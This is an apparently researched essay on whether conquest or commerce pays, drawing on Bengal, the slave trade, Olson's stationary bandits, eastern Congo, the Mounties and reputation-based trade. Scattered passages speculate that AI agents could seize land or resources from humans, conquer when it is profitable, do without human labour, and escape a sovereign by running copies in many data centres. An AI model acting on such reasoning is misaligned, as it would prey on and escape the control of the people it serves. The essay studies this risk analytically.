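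The next August, the emperor granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative?* notes that the decree called this a "free gift". According to Cast in Stone's *1765, The Grant of Diwani*, the company spent the revenue on its trade and its wars, so it could now buy Bengal's cloth with taxes collected there. Robert Clive, the company's governor, told the directors to expect about £1.65 million a year after expenses.

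The balance of power had changed. The Mughal empire was breaking up, and the company had built an army to fight the French. The main prize, the land tax, also survived the change of ruler, because the collectors and farmers were already there.

Bengal's taxpayers lost the most. The company kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70. Warren Hastings, a later governor, estimated that a third of the population died, though some historians think the toll was much lower. Many company officials made fortunes, but the company itself ran short of money and needed a £1.4 million government loan in 1773.

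Later British rulers found that even conquered taxpayers have some bargaining power. Officials feared that raising the land tax would cause unrest, and the tax's share of revenue fell from 53 per cent in 1865 to 40 per cent in 1910. When the people of Bardoli resisted a proposed increase of 22 per cent in 1928, the government cut the increase to 6 per cent.

### The Atlantic slave trade

For most of the slave trade, Europeans were too weak to conquer West Africa. Disease killed newcomers quickly, and African states controlled the routes inland. European captains therefore bought captives from African rulers and merchants, paying with cloth, metal and guns. Buyers and sellers both gained from this trade in people and had good reason to keep the peace with each other. British ships alone carried more than 2.5 million captives between 1701 and 1807, according to *Slavery and the British Industrial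 Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023).

Peace between trading partners therefore did not help people who were too weak to be partners. Demand from the coast also made raiding for captives more profitable, so in this case commerce increased predation. AI agents could likewise trade honestly with one another in things they had taken from humans.

When Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1833, it granted £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

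### Who profited

Heblich and colleagues used the compensation records, which show where slaveholders lived, to compare places within Britain. Slaveholding districts might have prospered anyway, so the researchers looked for differences in slave wealth that were due to luck. Bad weather lengthened some voyages, which caused more captives to die, and traders who lost money this way were more likely to leave the business. Districts whose traders had better luck with the weather held more slave wealth by 1833. They also had more cotton mills and fewer people working in agriculture.

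Heblich and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how much poorer Britain would have been without slavery. They found that slavery had raised national income in 1833 by 3.5 per cent, equal to about a decade of growth at the time. The incomes of capital owners were 11 per cent higher and those of landowners almost 1 per cent lower. In the places most involved in slavery, total income was over 40 per cent higher. These estimates rely on the model's assumptions about how slaveholders invested at home, and other historians think that slavery mattered less. They also cover only Britain's gains and leave out everything the enslaved people lost.

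The best-known accounts for the British Empire as a whole are those of the economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback, who studied the years 1860 to 1912. Balachandran (1990), summarising their book in *Imperialism*, reports that they compared 482 firms and found that investments in the empire were mostly more profitable than those at home or in foreign countries until the early 1880s, but less profitable for the next two decades. Defence, subsidies and other costs of empire came to about £0.95 a year per person in Britain. The middle classes paid more than their share through taxes, while investors among the upper classes and in London received more than they paid. Daunton reports that Londoners made up 58.5 per cent of the shareholders in the imperial firms sampled, but only 20.8 per cent in the domestic ones.

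Balachandran doubts that such accounts can be definitive, because they leave out how trade and capital flows across the empire depended on one another. *The British Empire, 1870-1914* criticises the way Davis and Huttenback calculated profits, and argues that Britain's defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. Britain's costs were also low partly because Indian taxes paid for the British troops stationed in India and for Indian troops sent to fight in China and Ethiopia. Dadabhai Naoroji, who in 1892 became the first Indian in the House of Commons, put the total drain from India to Britain at £30 million a year, which was roughly 2 per cent of British national income.

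Whether Britain as a whole profited is therefore uncertain. But the people who pressed for conquest were often investors and officials, who could gain even if the country lost, because taxpayers in Britain and India paid for the soldiers. An AI agent acting for itself would have to pay for its own wars, which would deter it from unprofitable conquests but not profitable ones.

None of the four places was an industrial economy. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, found that a ruthless occupier could also profit from an industrial society, contrary to Angell's argument that industrial wealth would vanish in a conqueror's hands. Liberman studied Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He found that development gave the occupier more ways to coerce people and gave the inhabitants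 more reason to collaborate. Germany took roughly a third of France's output during the Second World War.

So skilled labour is a weaker safeguard than *AGI and war* suggests, since a conqueror can threaten the workers instead of killing them, though these occupiers still needed the workers. Germany also lost what it had taken within a few years in both world wars, because a stronger coalition defeated it. But Japan held Korea from 1910 until its defeat in 1945, and the Soviet Union, which faced no such defeat, held eastern Europe for more than four decades.

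### Plunder against production

The best argument against giving conquest much credit for modern wealth is that there was never enough to steal. Angus Maddison's estimates of yearly income per head, in 1990 dollars, show how much incomes have grown:

| | 1820 | 2008 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | $670 | $7,600 | 11 times |
| United Kingdom | $1,700 | $23,700 | 14 times |
| Spain | $1,000 | $19,700 | 20 times |
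| India | $530 | $3,000 | 6 times |

Plunder only moves wealth from one person to another, so it can't raise the world average. If someone had seized everything the world produced in 1820 and divided it equally, each person would have had $670. The other $6,900 or so that the average person had in 2008 must have come from higher production.

Even impossibly successful plunder would explain little of how a single country such as Britain got rich. India had about 209 million people in 1820. If each had needed $400 a year to survive, and Britain had taken everything above that at no cost to itself, it would have collected about $28 billion a year, or $1,300 for each of the 21 million people in the United Kingdom. Their average income would have risen from $1,700 to $3,000. That gain is about 6 per cent of the increase that actually took place by 2008, and the real drain from India was far smaller.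 Spain's figures also suggest that plunder explains little. After nearly three centuries of American silver, the average Spaniard in 1820 was much poorer than the average Briton, and most of Spain's growth came after it had lost its empire.

Plunder may have mattered more as investment capital than as income. But Heblich and colleagues estimate that slavery brought a gain of about a decade's growth, which is still small compared with a fourteenfold rise.

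The arithmetic is convincing evidence that modern wealth comes mostly from production, but people took some of the means to produce it by force. Silver from Potosí, sugar from slave plantations and wheat from land that settlers had taken all count as production. An agent can seize land and then produce on it, and the more productive the agent is, the more the land is worth to it. Higher productivity can therefore make conquest more tempting, even when nearly all of the agent's income comes from production.

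### Europeans in the Americas as a model for AI

Two conditions were present in all four cases. One side was much stronger than the people it exploited, and force did not destroy what it wanted, whether that was ore, trees, a tax system or people's capacity to work. West Africa shows how much the first condition matters, because profitable trade did not protect African states once they became easy to conquer. Europeans had traded on the coast for four centuries, but they seized most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century, once they had steamships, machine guns and quinine against malaria. They ruled about a tenth of Africa in 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914.

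In the online debate about AI and trade, one commenter offered the sixteenth-century Americas as the best example of conquest beating trade. The commenter suggested that Europe's technological lead made conquest more profitable than trade based on comparative advantage, in which each side specialises in the tasks for which it gives up the least other output. Europeans could easily have got rich lawfully, for instance by buying large tracts of land for a few manufactured goods, yet they often took the land by force. The commenter conceded that trade with AIs might be easier because they would share a language with humans. Another objection in the same discussion was that trade might last for years or even decades, but nothing would stop AIs that wanted something different in the long run.

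The analogy is imperfect because epidemics helped the Spaniards without their planning it, and AI agents would not get that advantage by accident. Historians disagree about how much of the population loss disease caused. Gil Montero thinks forced labour and forced resettlement did more damage than disease in the Andes.

The Spaniards also arrived during a civil war between two Inca heirs and had thousands of indigenous warriors on their side. The conflict did not divide neatly into Spaniards and natives, and this helped the Spaniards win. In the Dung discussion, the defender of trade made a similar point, doubting that a conflict would divide neatly into humans and machines.

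The most important difference between AI systems and the Spaniards is that humans build AI systems, can study and retrain them, and own the computers and power stations they run on. The Incas could not inspect the Spaniards before they arrived or cut off their supplies from Spain. Barnett's hope that AIs will grow up inside human law depends on this difference. But Bengal is a closer parallel than Peru, because the English company started there as a licensed merchant and depended on Indian bankers, weavers and soldiers. It took power partly through a legal grant from an emperor whose army it had just beaten.

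The comparison is worse for humans when it includes labour, because past conquerors needed human workers. Spaniards needed tens of thousands of Andean workers, and the rulers of Bengal needed millions of farmers. Even on Banda, the Dutch wanted about 2,000 people to pick nutmeg, and they let some of the islanders who had fled come back. AI agents that could do all the work themselves would not need even that many.

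## What a state monopoly on violence adds to commerce

No court would punish the Spaniards in Peru or the Dutch on the Banda Islands for what they took, whereas anyone who raided a warehouse in Seville or Amsterdam risked hanging. Perhaps people trade with their neighbours mainly because a state punishes robbery, and Montesquieu credited commerce with what judges and police had achieved.

### From Hobbes to Elias

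The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He started from the premise that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a trick or with help from others, so nobody is safe. Without a common power to fear, people fight over goods, over reputation and out of distrust. Even contented people have reason to attack first if they expect to be attacked later. Nobody builds or plants much, since others may take the results. Hobbes thought promises were worthless unless someone could enforce them, so everyone should give up the use of force to a sovereign who could punish anyone.

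In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 and cooperating with one yields 3. If a sovereign fines every defector 3, the 5 falls to 2 and the payoff from mutual defection falls from 1 to −2. Each party now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so they no longer have to trust each other. If the sovereign catches only half of all defectors, a fine above 4 has the same effect.

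The argument is weaker when the parties are very unequal. A party that nobody can hurt gains nothing from a sovereign's protection and loses its freedom to take from others. Hobbes thought no such person existed, but an AI with copies in many data centres might come close.

In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on violence. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state allows, for example in self-defence. Weber defined the state by its means because states have pursued almost every end. His definition therefore covers both states that protect their subjects' property and states that confiscate it.

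The sociologist Norbert Elias described how such monopolies changed people's habits in *The Civilizing Process* (1939). Medieval Europe had many lords with private armies, and a lord who didn't expand risked losing his land to a neighbour who did. This competition eventually left a few kings in control of both armies and taxes. Taxes paid for the soldiers who enforced their collection. Warriors who had lived by plunder now had to seek favour at a royal court, where drawing a sword in anger could ruin a man's career. Nobles learned to control their tempers and plan ahead, and other classes copied them. Elias also gave commerce some credit, because longer chains of trade made people depend on more strangers. He relied largely on old books of manners, but the long fall in European homicide fits his account fairly well.

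### Rulers as bandits

The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that obtained order by agreeing to set up a sovereign, as people do in Hobbes's account. In a society of a million, each person gets about a millionth of the benefit of public order but bears the full burden of their own effort to create it.

Olson thought order usually came from bandits who settled down. When roving bandits take everything they find and leave, people stop producing much. A bandit who stays and keeps other bandits out can instead tax people every year, like the earlier ruler who took only a third of the harvest. He also gains by preventing murder and theft, because every subject pays him taxes. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. In the 1920s, most people under the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang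 apparently preferred his steady taxes to the raids of a roving bandit called White Wolf.

A ruler with a monopoly on violence still takes all he can. In one of Olson's examples, the ruler collects the most when he taxes a third of all income. At that rate, the last dollar he collects reduces national income by three dollars. He would have collected one of those three in tax, so he breaks even. A democratic majority that also earned a third of the nation's income in the market would lose two dollars for the same dollar of tax, one in tax revenue and one in earnings, so it would choose a lower rate.

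Rulers who don't expect to last have more reason to seize property. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to stay for 20 years will collect 160 and does better to leave the mill alone, but one who expects to stay for 10 would collect only 80 and does better to seize it. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life.

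Olson's ruler protects people because they produce more than they consume. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, since a captive's surplus wouldn't support the guards. An AI ruler with better workers available would have just as little reason to protect people for their taxes, even if its lack of a natural lifespan might make it seem preferable to a king.

The sociologist Charles Tilly took a harsher view of rulers in a 1985 essay, comparing the making of European states to organised crime. A racketeer creates a danger and charges for protection against it, and Tilly thought kings did much the same when they provoked their neighbours and then taxed their subjects for defence. Kings eliminated rivals at home and abroad, protected their supporters and raised the money to do so, mostly without intending to build a state. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent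 political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, so the peace inside modern European states is partly a result of conquest.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Few early rulers left records of how they began to tax and protect people. Researchers can study a modern version of this process in eastern Congo, because the central government lost control of much of the region in the 1990s. For Sánchez de la Sierra's *On the Origins of the State* (2018), ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. They interviewed households in private and compared the answers with those of village elders and people who worked in mining.

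The study relies on two price rises that began outside Congo. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in electronics, and the price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Porters carry coltan out of the mines in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, which are easy to tax, whereas a miner can hide a day's gold.

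The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. But armed groups often stayed at the mines, taxed the sacks of ore as they left and guarded the miners. Doubling the coltan price raised a combined measure of this taxation and protection by 0.16 standard deviations. When the gold price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived, sold work permits and taxed the food markets. Doubling the gold price raised a similar measure there by 0.33 standard deviations.

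Some of these groups look much like governments. One had 2,377 members in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It punished theft, kept a census and had its own anthem. It charged businesses a 10 per cent tax on turnover, a rate it had set to compete with the Congolese state's.

Whether the villagers benefited depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured their welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Compared with villages that had no settled armed group, welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which also taxed illegally. It was no higher under armed groups that represented foreign interests. In a second test, based on the 2003 peace agreement, after which many groups withdrew, the estimated gain from militias was 0.71 standard deviations.

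Armed groups choose where to settle, and people misremember events from ten years ago, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, and the contrast between the groups is more informative. The foreign-backed groups provided security at the mines about as often as the militias did, yet the villagers were no better off on balance. Self-interest can therefore explain why a bandit protects people, but it doesn't guarantee that they benefit.

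*On the Ends of the State*, a follow-up study by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, tested Olson's point about time by examining a military operation that permanently stopped bandits from taxing certain remote villages. The same bandits then began to rob those villages violently. Like a ruler about to lose power, they no longer had a reason to leave the villagers anything to tax the next year.

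### Policing the frontier

A better-known test comes from the Canadian prairies, where the Mounties, a federal police force, built forts before most settlers arrived. In The New York Times' *Canada's History of Violence* (2015), the economist Pascual Restrepo reported that communities at least 62 miles from a fort during the settlement still had 45 per cent more homicides per head in 2014, and 55 per cent more violent crime, than those closer to one. The difference remained when he allowed for population and urbanisation.

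There are no local homicide figures from the settlement period, so Restrepo used the census of 1911. Far from the forts, widows outnumbered widowers, which suggests that unusually many men had died. Accidents may have killed some of them, but homicide may have killed others, since men kill other men more often than they kill women.

Restrepo then looked at 737 professional ice hockey players born on the prairies. Those from areas beyond the Mounties' reach averaged about 1.4 penalty minutes a game, compared with about 1 for the others. The gap remained between players on the same team and in the same position, even though they now had the same referees. He concluded that settlers without police had learned to defend themselves and their honour, and had taught their children to do the same. According to the abstract in Past Speaks' *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace*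 (2015), early policing also weakened cultures of violence that immigrants had brought with them.

The government didn't place its forts at random, and remote places may differ from others in ways that Restrepo could not measure. Still, current policing can't easily explain the hockey results, which support Elias's view that a state's control can become a habit. Agents without a culture or an upbringing might respond to the police but never acquire the habit.

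Killing was more common on the American frontier, where law was weaker. Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026), in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, collected records of violence between settlers and more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government caused most of the conflicts, and the killing stopped when state institutions arrived. By then, settlers had taken much of the land. Government did not always keep the peace, either. In the 1850s, the state of California paid militias to attack Native Americans.

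### When the police disappear

Police strikes seem to offer a simpler test. In October 1969 Montreal's police stopped work for about 16 hours. Robbers held up half a dozen banks, and looters emptied about a hundred shops. Part of the violence came from a dispute between taxi drivers and a limousine company, which might have turned violent even without the strike.

People remember the Montreal police strike because it went so badly. The sociologist Erdwin Pfuhl (1983) compared reported crime before, during and after police strikes in 11 American cities and found no consistent increase. Victims may report fewer crimes during a strike, and criminals know that the police will soon be back.

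A longer absence of police had a clearer effect. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested much of its police force, and only improvised patrols replaced it until the war ended. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenæs reported that robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred. Fraud, where the victim usually knows who did it, increased much less. Crime had already been rising during the occupation, but the difference between robbery and fraud is what one would expect if fear of getting caught had been preventing robberies.

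### Restraining people and restraining the state

A state that stops people from robbing each other may still rob them itself. Acemoglu and Johnson (2005), in *Unbundling Institutions*, compared up to 71 former European colonies to find out which of these dangers does more economic harm. They measured restraint on the state mainly by a score from 1 to 7 for the limits on a country's chief executive. They measured the enforcement of private contracts by the number and complexity of the legal steps needed to collect a bad cheque or a business debt. Collecting a simple business debt took 50 days in New Zealand and 495 in the Dominican Republic, where it cost more than four times the average yearly income.

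Rich countries can afford better institutions, so a correlation between institutions and wealth is weak evidence that institutions make countries rich. Acemoglu and Johnson used colonial history to address this problem. Where diseases killed many Europeans, colonisers tended to set up governments that extracted wealth from the inhabitants, and those countries still restrain their rulers less. Among former British colonies, the average score for restraints on rulers was 5.6 where few settlers died and 3.8 where many did. Contract enforcement depended more on which legal system the colonisers had brought. Collecting a debt took about 20 steps in former colonies with English law and about 33 in those with French law.

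Countries that restrained their rulers were much richer, invested more and had more private credit. Once Acemoglu and Johnson accounted for these restraints, poor contract enforcement had no visible effect on income or investment, although it did go with smaller stock markets. They suggest that lenders can cope with slow courts by charging more interest or dealing with borrowers they know. Contracts can't protect people from the state, because the state enforces them. Braunfels (2016), in *Further Unbundling Institutions*, also found that limits on political elites had a strong effect, and saw no sign that contract rules raised incomes.

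The historical method is open to dispute. The economist David Albouy pointed out in 2012 that 36 of the 64 countries in the original data on settler deaths were assigned figures from other countries. Settlers also brought skills and schools, which could have raised incomes regardless of constitutions. And since every country in the comparison had a government, the study can't show how people fare without one. It does suggest that a monopoly on violence is not enough to make people rich.

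### Commerce and the state side by side

Comparing places that had commerce, a strong state, both or neither gives a rough idea of what each contributes.

| | Little commerce | Much commerce |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak or no state** | Forager bands: little to steal, and nobody gets rich | Congo's coltan mines in 2000: a valuable trade that attracted attacks |
| **Strong state** | North Korea: public order, but most people are poor | South Korea: people mostly get rich by producing and selling |

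Foragers show that peace does not always need a state. Olson argued that bands of 50 or 100 people can keep order by agreement, because each family's conduct visibly affects the others. Most of the killings Fry and Söderberg counted among foragers were not predation, but these bands had little wealth to take.

The rise in the price of coltan made the mines targets before it brought them protection. Similarly, the fur trade reached the Canadian prairies well over a century before Canadian rule did. Yet Macleod and Rollason (1997) describe a very high level of violence between Indigenous bands there before 1870, which they attribute to the lack of a central authority, and say that Canadian law ended it abruptly. Trade without a state is not always so dangerous, since merchants have sometimes enforced their own rules.

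The two Koreas had the same language and much the same history until 1945, and both have had strong governments for most of the time since. The North suppressed most private trade, while the South built its economy on exports. South Korea's central bank estimates that the average income in the South is roughly 30 times that in the North. Restraints on rulers can't account for the whole gap, because much of the South's growth came before 1987, under dictators.

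These cases suggest that production and trade create wealth, while the state mainly protects it from robbers. But trade and an effective state together did not bring peace to everyone. Britain and the Netherlands had effective states and some of the world's busiest markets when their trading companies conquered Bengal and the Banda Islands. Their courts protected property much better in London and Amsterdam than in the places those companies ruled.

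It is hard to tell how much of the decline in predation is due to commerce and how much to the state, because each helps the other grow. States build roads, issue coins and hang pirates. Trade gives rulers money, which Elias pointed out let kings pay soldiers wages instead of rewarding them with land. If a town gets a market and a police station in the same decade and robbery falls, either could be responsible. Comparing it only with towns that have equally good policing could miss part of the market's effect, because revenue from the market may have paid for the police.

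The most useful evidence comes from cases where either trade or state power changed for outside reasons. Demand for a video game console raised the value of Congolese coltan, which at first led to more attacks. The Mounties arrived before most settlers did, and places near their forts became less violent. Neither case is typical of commerce or states in general, but together they suggest that the state did more than commerce to reduce robbery.

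### The monopolist as predator

John Locke thought Hobbes's absolute ruler was more dangerous than the violence he was meant to prevent. He wrote in 1689 that people would be foolish to protect themselves from polecats and foxes and then think it safe to be devoured by lions. In the break-even calculation, a ruler who attacks unarmed subjects is almost certain to succeed and loses little in the attempt.

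Even a secure ruler may not behave like Olson's rancher. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Olson's argument depends on a ruler who acts much like a profit-seeking business, and gave Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Stalin's government seized so much grain in 1932 and 1933 that millions of its taxpayers starved.

The Mounties stopped bands from fighting each other, but they also helped Canada keep the bands' land. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives notes that they combined military, police and judicial functions from their founding in 1873. After 1885 they helped to enforce a system under which First Nations people needed a pass from a government agent to leave their reserves, although no law required one.

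Rulers often want to promise not to confiscate anything, since people would invest more if they believed the promise. But Olson points out that nobody can enforce an absolute ruler's promise, because the ruler can overrule any judge. This commitment problem costs both the ruler and his subjects money.

A state strong enough to protect property can also seize it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that England largely solved this problem after the revolution of 1688. Its Stuart kings had forced rich subjects to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying his bankers. After the revolution, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and judges gained secure tenure. Lenders grew more confident, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on it fell from 14 per cent in the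 early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s. Gregory Clark objected in 1996 that private returns on land and capital hardly changed after 1688, which suggests that most private property was already safe. The new rules may have mattered mainly to people who lent to the government.

Olson argued that these rules lasted because no faction in England was strong enough to defeat all the others. Each therefore preferred a Parliament that included its rivals and courts that none of them controlled. On this view, the constitution depended on a balance of power and could not have created one.

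Rulers also have to bargain when they need taxes that people can avoid paying. When the gold price rose in Congo, armed groups that could not find the gold set up tax offices in the villages. When the coltan price rose, they could get their income from the sacks of coltan at the mines, and they dismantled tax offices and courts in the villages nearby. A ruler with an oil field generally needs his subjects' cooperation less than one who taxes their wages, and a ruler whose income came from AI workers might not need it at all.

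Subjects can also limit a ruler by leaving. If moving abroad would cost a merchant 10, he will leave once his ruler charges him over 10 more than the ruler next door would. After Spanish troops retook Antwerp in 1585, about half of its people left within a few years, and many of its merchants helped make Amsterdam rich. But a ruler can close the border, as East Germany did in 1961 after losing some 3 million people. Subjects also need another ruler who will let them in.

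In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), North, Weingast and the economist John Wallis doubted that most states have ever had the monopoly that Weber described. Usually several powerful people command armed followers. They keep the peace because each has privileges, such as sole control of a port, that would lose value in a war. A general who earns 10 a year from a port in peacetime and would earn 4 during a war will not fight unless he expects to gain more than 6 from fighting. His port is so profitable because others are barred from competing with him. North, Wallis and Weingast estimated that only about 15 per cent of the world's population lived in countries where almost anyone could start a business or a political party under the same rules as the elite.

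Those countries got there gradually, first giving elites secure rights against one another and later extending those rights to everyone else. Before that, peace was a deal among people who could have fought. AI agents capable of serious violence might be able to join such a deal, but humans with no weapons, taxes or labour to withhold would have little to bargain with.

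## How reputation protects trade without a state

Merchants have often traded where no state could punish a cheat, and many kept their word because they wanted to go on trading. Barnett relies on the same mechanism when he predicts that other agents would distrust a violent AI.

### Why repetition can make honesty pay

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each party gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a party that defects against a cooperator gets 5. Suppose the two parties meet every year instead of once, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

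Whether this keeps them honest depends on the discount factor, δ, the present value of one unit received a round later. It is low if a party is impatient or if the dealings may soon end. If a unit received next round is worth 0.95 now, but the two have only an even chance of meeting again, δ is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

A party that always cooperates gets 3 now, 3δ for the next round, 3δ² for the one after and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − δ). A party that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Honesty is at least as good when

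3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In general, if T is the temptation payoff (here 5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3) and P the punishment payoff (1), honesty pays when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

| Discount factor | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating, then permanent punishment | Share of cheating that must come to light | Largest single prize a trader will resist |
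|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | Even 100% is too little | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 67% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 25% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 11% | 21 |

If cheating often stays secret, only patient traders will be honest. A trader with a discount factor of 0.9 will stay honest if at least one act of cheating in nine is discovered, but at 0.6, at least two in three must be.

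A very large prize can tempt even a patient trader. If he loses his reputation, he earns 2 less in every later round, a loss worth 18 today at a discount factor of 0.9. He also gives up the 3 he would get by cooperating now, so he will resist a prize of up to 21. If he could seize his partner's business and earn 4 a round from it alone, no discount factor would make cooperating for 3 a round more attractive.

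Cooperation also breaks down when players know which round is the last, at least if they are perfectly rational. If the tenth round is the last, neither player has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect then anyway, cooperating in the ninth round brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. But when Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had students play many ten-round games in the 1980s, experienced players usually cooperated until near the end.

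Permanent punishment is harsher than it needs to be. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with these same payoffs. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, won the first tournament of 14 entries. It also won the second, which had 62 entries, although the entrants knew the first result.

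Tit for tat never scores more than its partner in a single match. It won by cooperating with many different programs, and it might not have won against a different set of entries. Because it forgives, it deters less, and with these payoffs it needs a discount factor of at least two-thirds. If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes cooperation for defection, they can keep retaliating against each other indefinitely.

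According to a more general result in game theory, the folk theorem, almost any arrangement can last if the parties care enough about the future, can see what the others have done, and each get more than they could secure on their own. Repetition can therefore sustain unfair arrangements close to tribute as well as fair trade. Suppose one party cooperates only every other round while the other always cooperates. The first averages 4 a round and the second 1.5. At a discount factor of 0.9 this can last indefinitely, because the second would get only 1 a round if cooperation ended.

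### The Maghribi traders

The most famous historical example is the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to distant ports, where their agents could steal the goods or lie about the sale price. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, the economist Avner Greif (1993) argued that a "coalition" of traders kept these agents honest by sharing news about them and refusing to hire any agent who had cheated a member.

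Greif argues that even merchants who have lost nothing have a reason to join such a boycott. An agent with a ruined reputation has less to lose by cheating again, so he is a worse risk than one whose reputation is intact. Merchants therefore avoid him out of self-interest, as long as each expects the others to do the same. The threat may still fail if good agents are scarce, since a merchant may prefer a known cheat to no agent at all.

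The evidence comes from letters and other papers that the traders left in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and later that nobody would go into partnership with him. Another trader, Samhun ben Da'ud, wrote that his reputation was being ruined. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, he had asked an associate to pay two of his creditors, the associate hadn't done it, and the creditors were writing to people all around the Mediterranean. If his account is true, his reputation was suffering because of his associate's failure to pay.

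The economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected Greif's account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders also used courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accepted that some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates, but thought it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. In their view, the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

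Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied to Edwards and Ogilvie case by case. He pointed out that the word *majlis* in Abun's letter, which they had read as evidence of an accusation in a court of law, can mean any place where people gather. He also said that the works they cited contained only four disputes with agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. In another case, a merchant appealed to a court several times against an agent in Tunisia without success. People who owed the agent money then withheld payment, although Edwards and Ogilvie thought these debts concerned his late father's estate.

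Greif's comparison with Genoa is stronger evidence than any single letter. He found that only about 2 per cent of the Maghribis' agents were Muslims, whereas in the mid-twelfth century Genoese merchants entrusted at least 18 per cent of the goods they sent through agents to non-Genoese. About 71 per cent of regular Maghribi traders worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent in Genoa. His theory predicts this difference because an agent who entrusts his own goods to others has more to lose by cheating.

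Greif makes a good case that reputation mattered and that uninvolved traders responded to accusations. The evidence that courts mattered little is weaker, because the traders did not deposit their papers systematically and many lawsuits may be missing from them. Greif accepts that courts registered agreements, settled some debts and publicized misconduct. The historian Jessica Goldberg (2012) also describes the merchants using both gossip and legal mechanisms. So the Maghribis are good evidence that reputation can do much to enforce contracts, but not that trade can flourish without any courts.

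### Judges without police

News travels less reliably in a larger community. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modeled traders who rarely or never meet the same partner twice. If each trader knows how his partner behaved last time, he can punish a cheat on behalf of the victim. With the paper's payoffs, this keeps everyone honest if traders value a gain in the next period at least two-thirds as much as the same gain now. If traders know nothing about new partners, everyone cheats every time, however patient they are.

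Keeping everyone informed about everyone else would be expensive, so Milgrom and colleagues added a judge who keeps records but has no police. The system works as follows:

1. Before trading, each party pays to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. If either has one, or if either failed to ask, they don't trade.
3. If one party cheats, the victim can complain, but only if he made the inquiry.
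4. The judge awards damages, and the cheat decides whether to pay.
5. If he refuses, the judge records it, and nobody will trade with him again.

A cheat pays because he wants to keep trading. The third rule also gives traders a selfish reason to check each other's records, which they might otherwise leave to others. If an inquiry costs half of what each party gains from honest trade, and complaints are cheap enough, the discount factor (the weight traders give to future profits) has to be at least 0.67 instead of 0.5 for them to stay honest. In Milgrom and colleagues' harshest example, cheating is seven times as profitable as honest trade and a complaint costs three times the profit from an honest deal, yet traders stay honest at a discount factor of 0.9. The judge might threaten to damage honest traders' reputations unless they bribe him, and the system can survive only some such threats.

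The model draws on the "law merchant", a body of commercial rules that medieval merchants are supposed to have developed for themselves, and on the Champagne fairs, where much of Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The historical evidence for the model is weak. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found no private judges at the fairs. The counts of Champagne appointed the officials who judged merchants' disputes, and by the 1260s these officials could fine, imprison and confiscate. Towns and churches ran competing courts. Edwards and Ogilvie also cite legal historians who have found no universal merchant code.

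The model's logic still partly holds, because the officials had limited power over foreigners. They often threatened people beyond their reach with exclusion from the fairs, which would matter only to those who wanted to come back.

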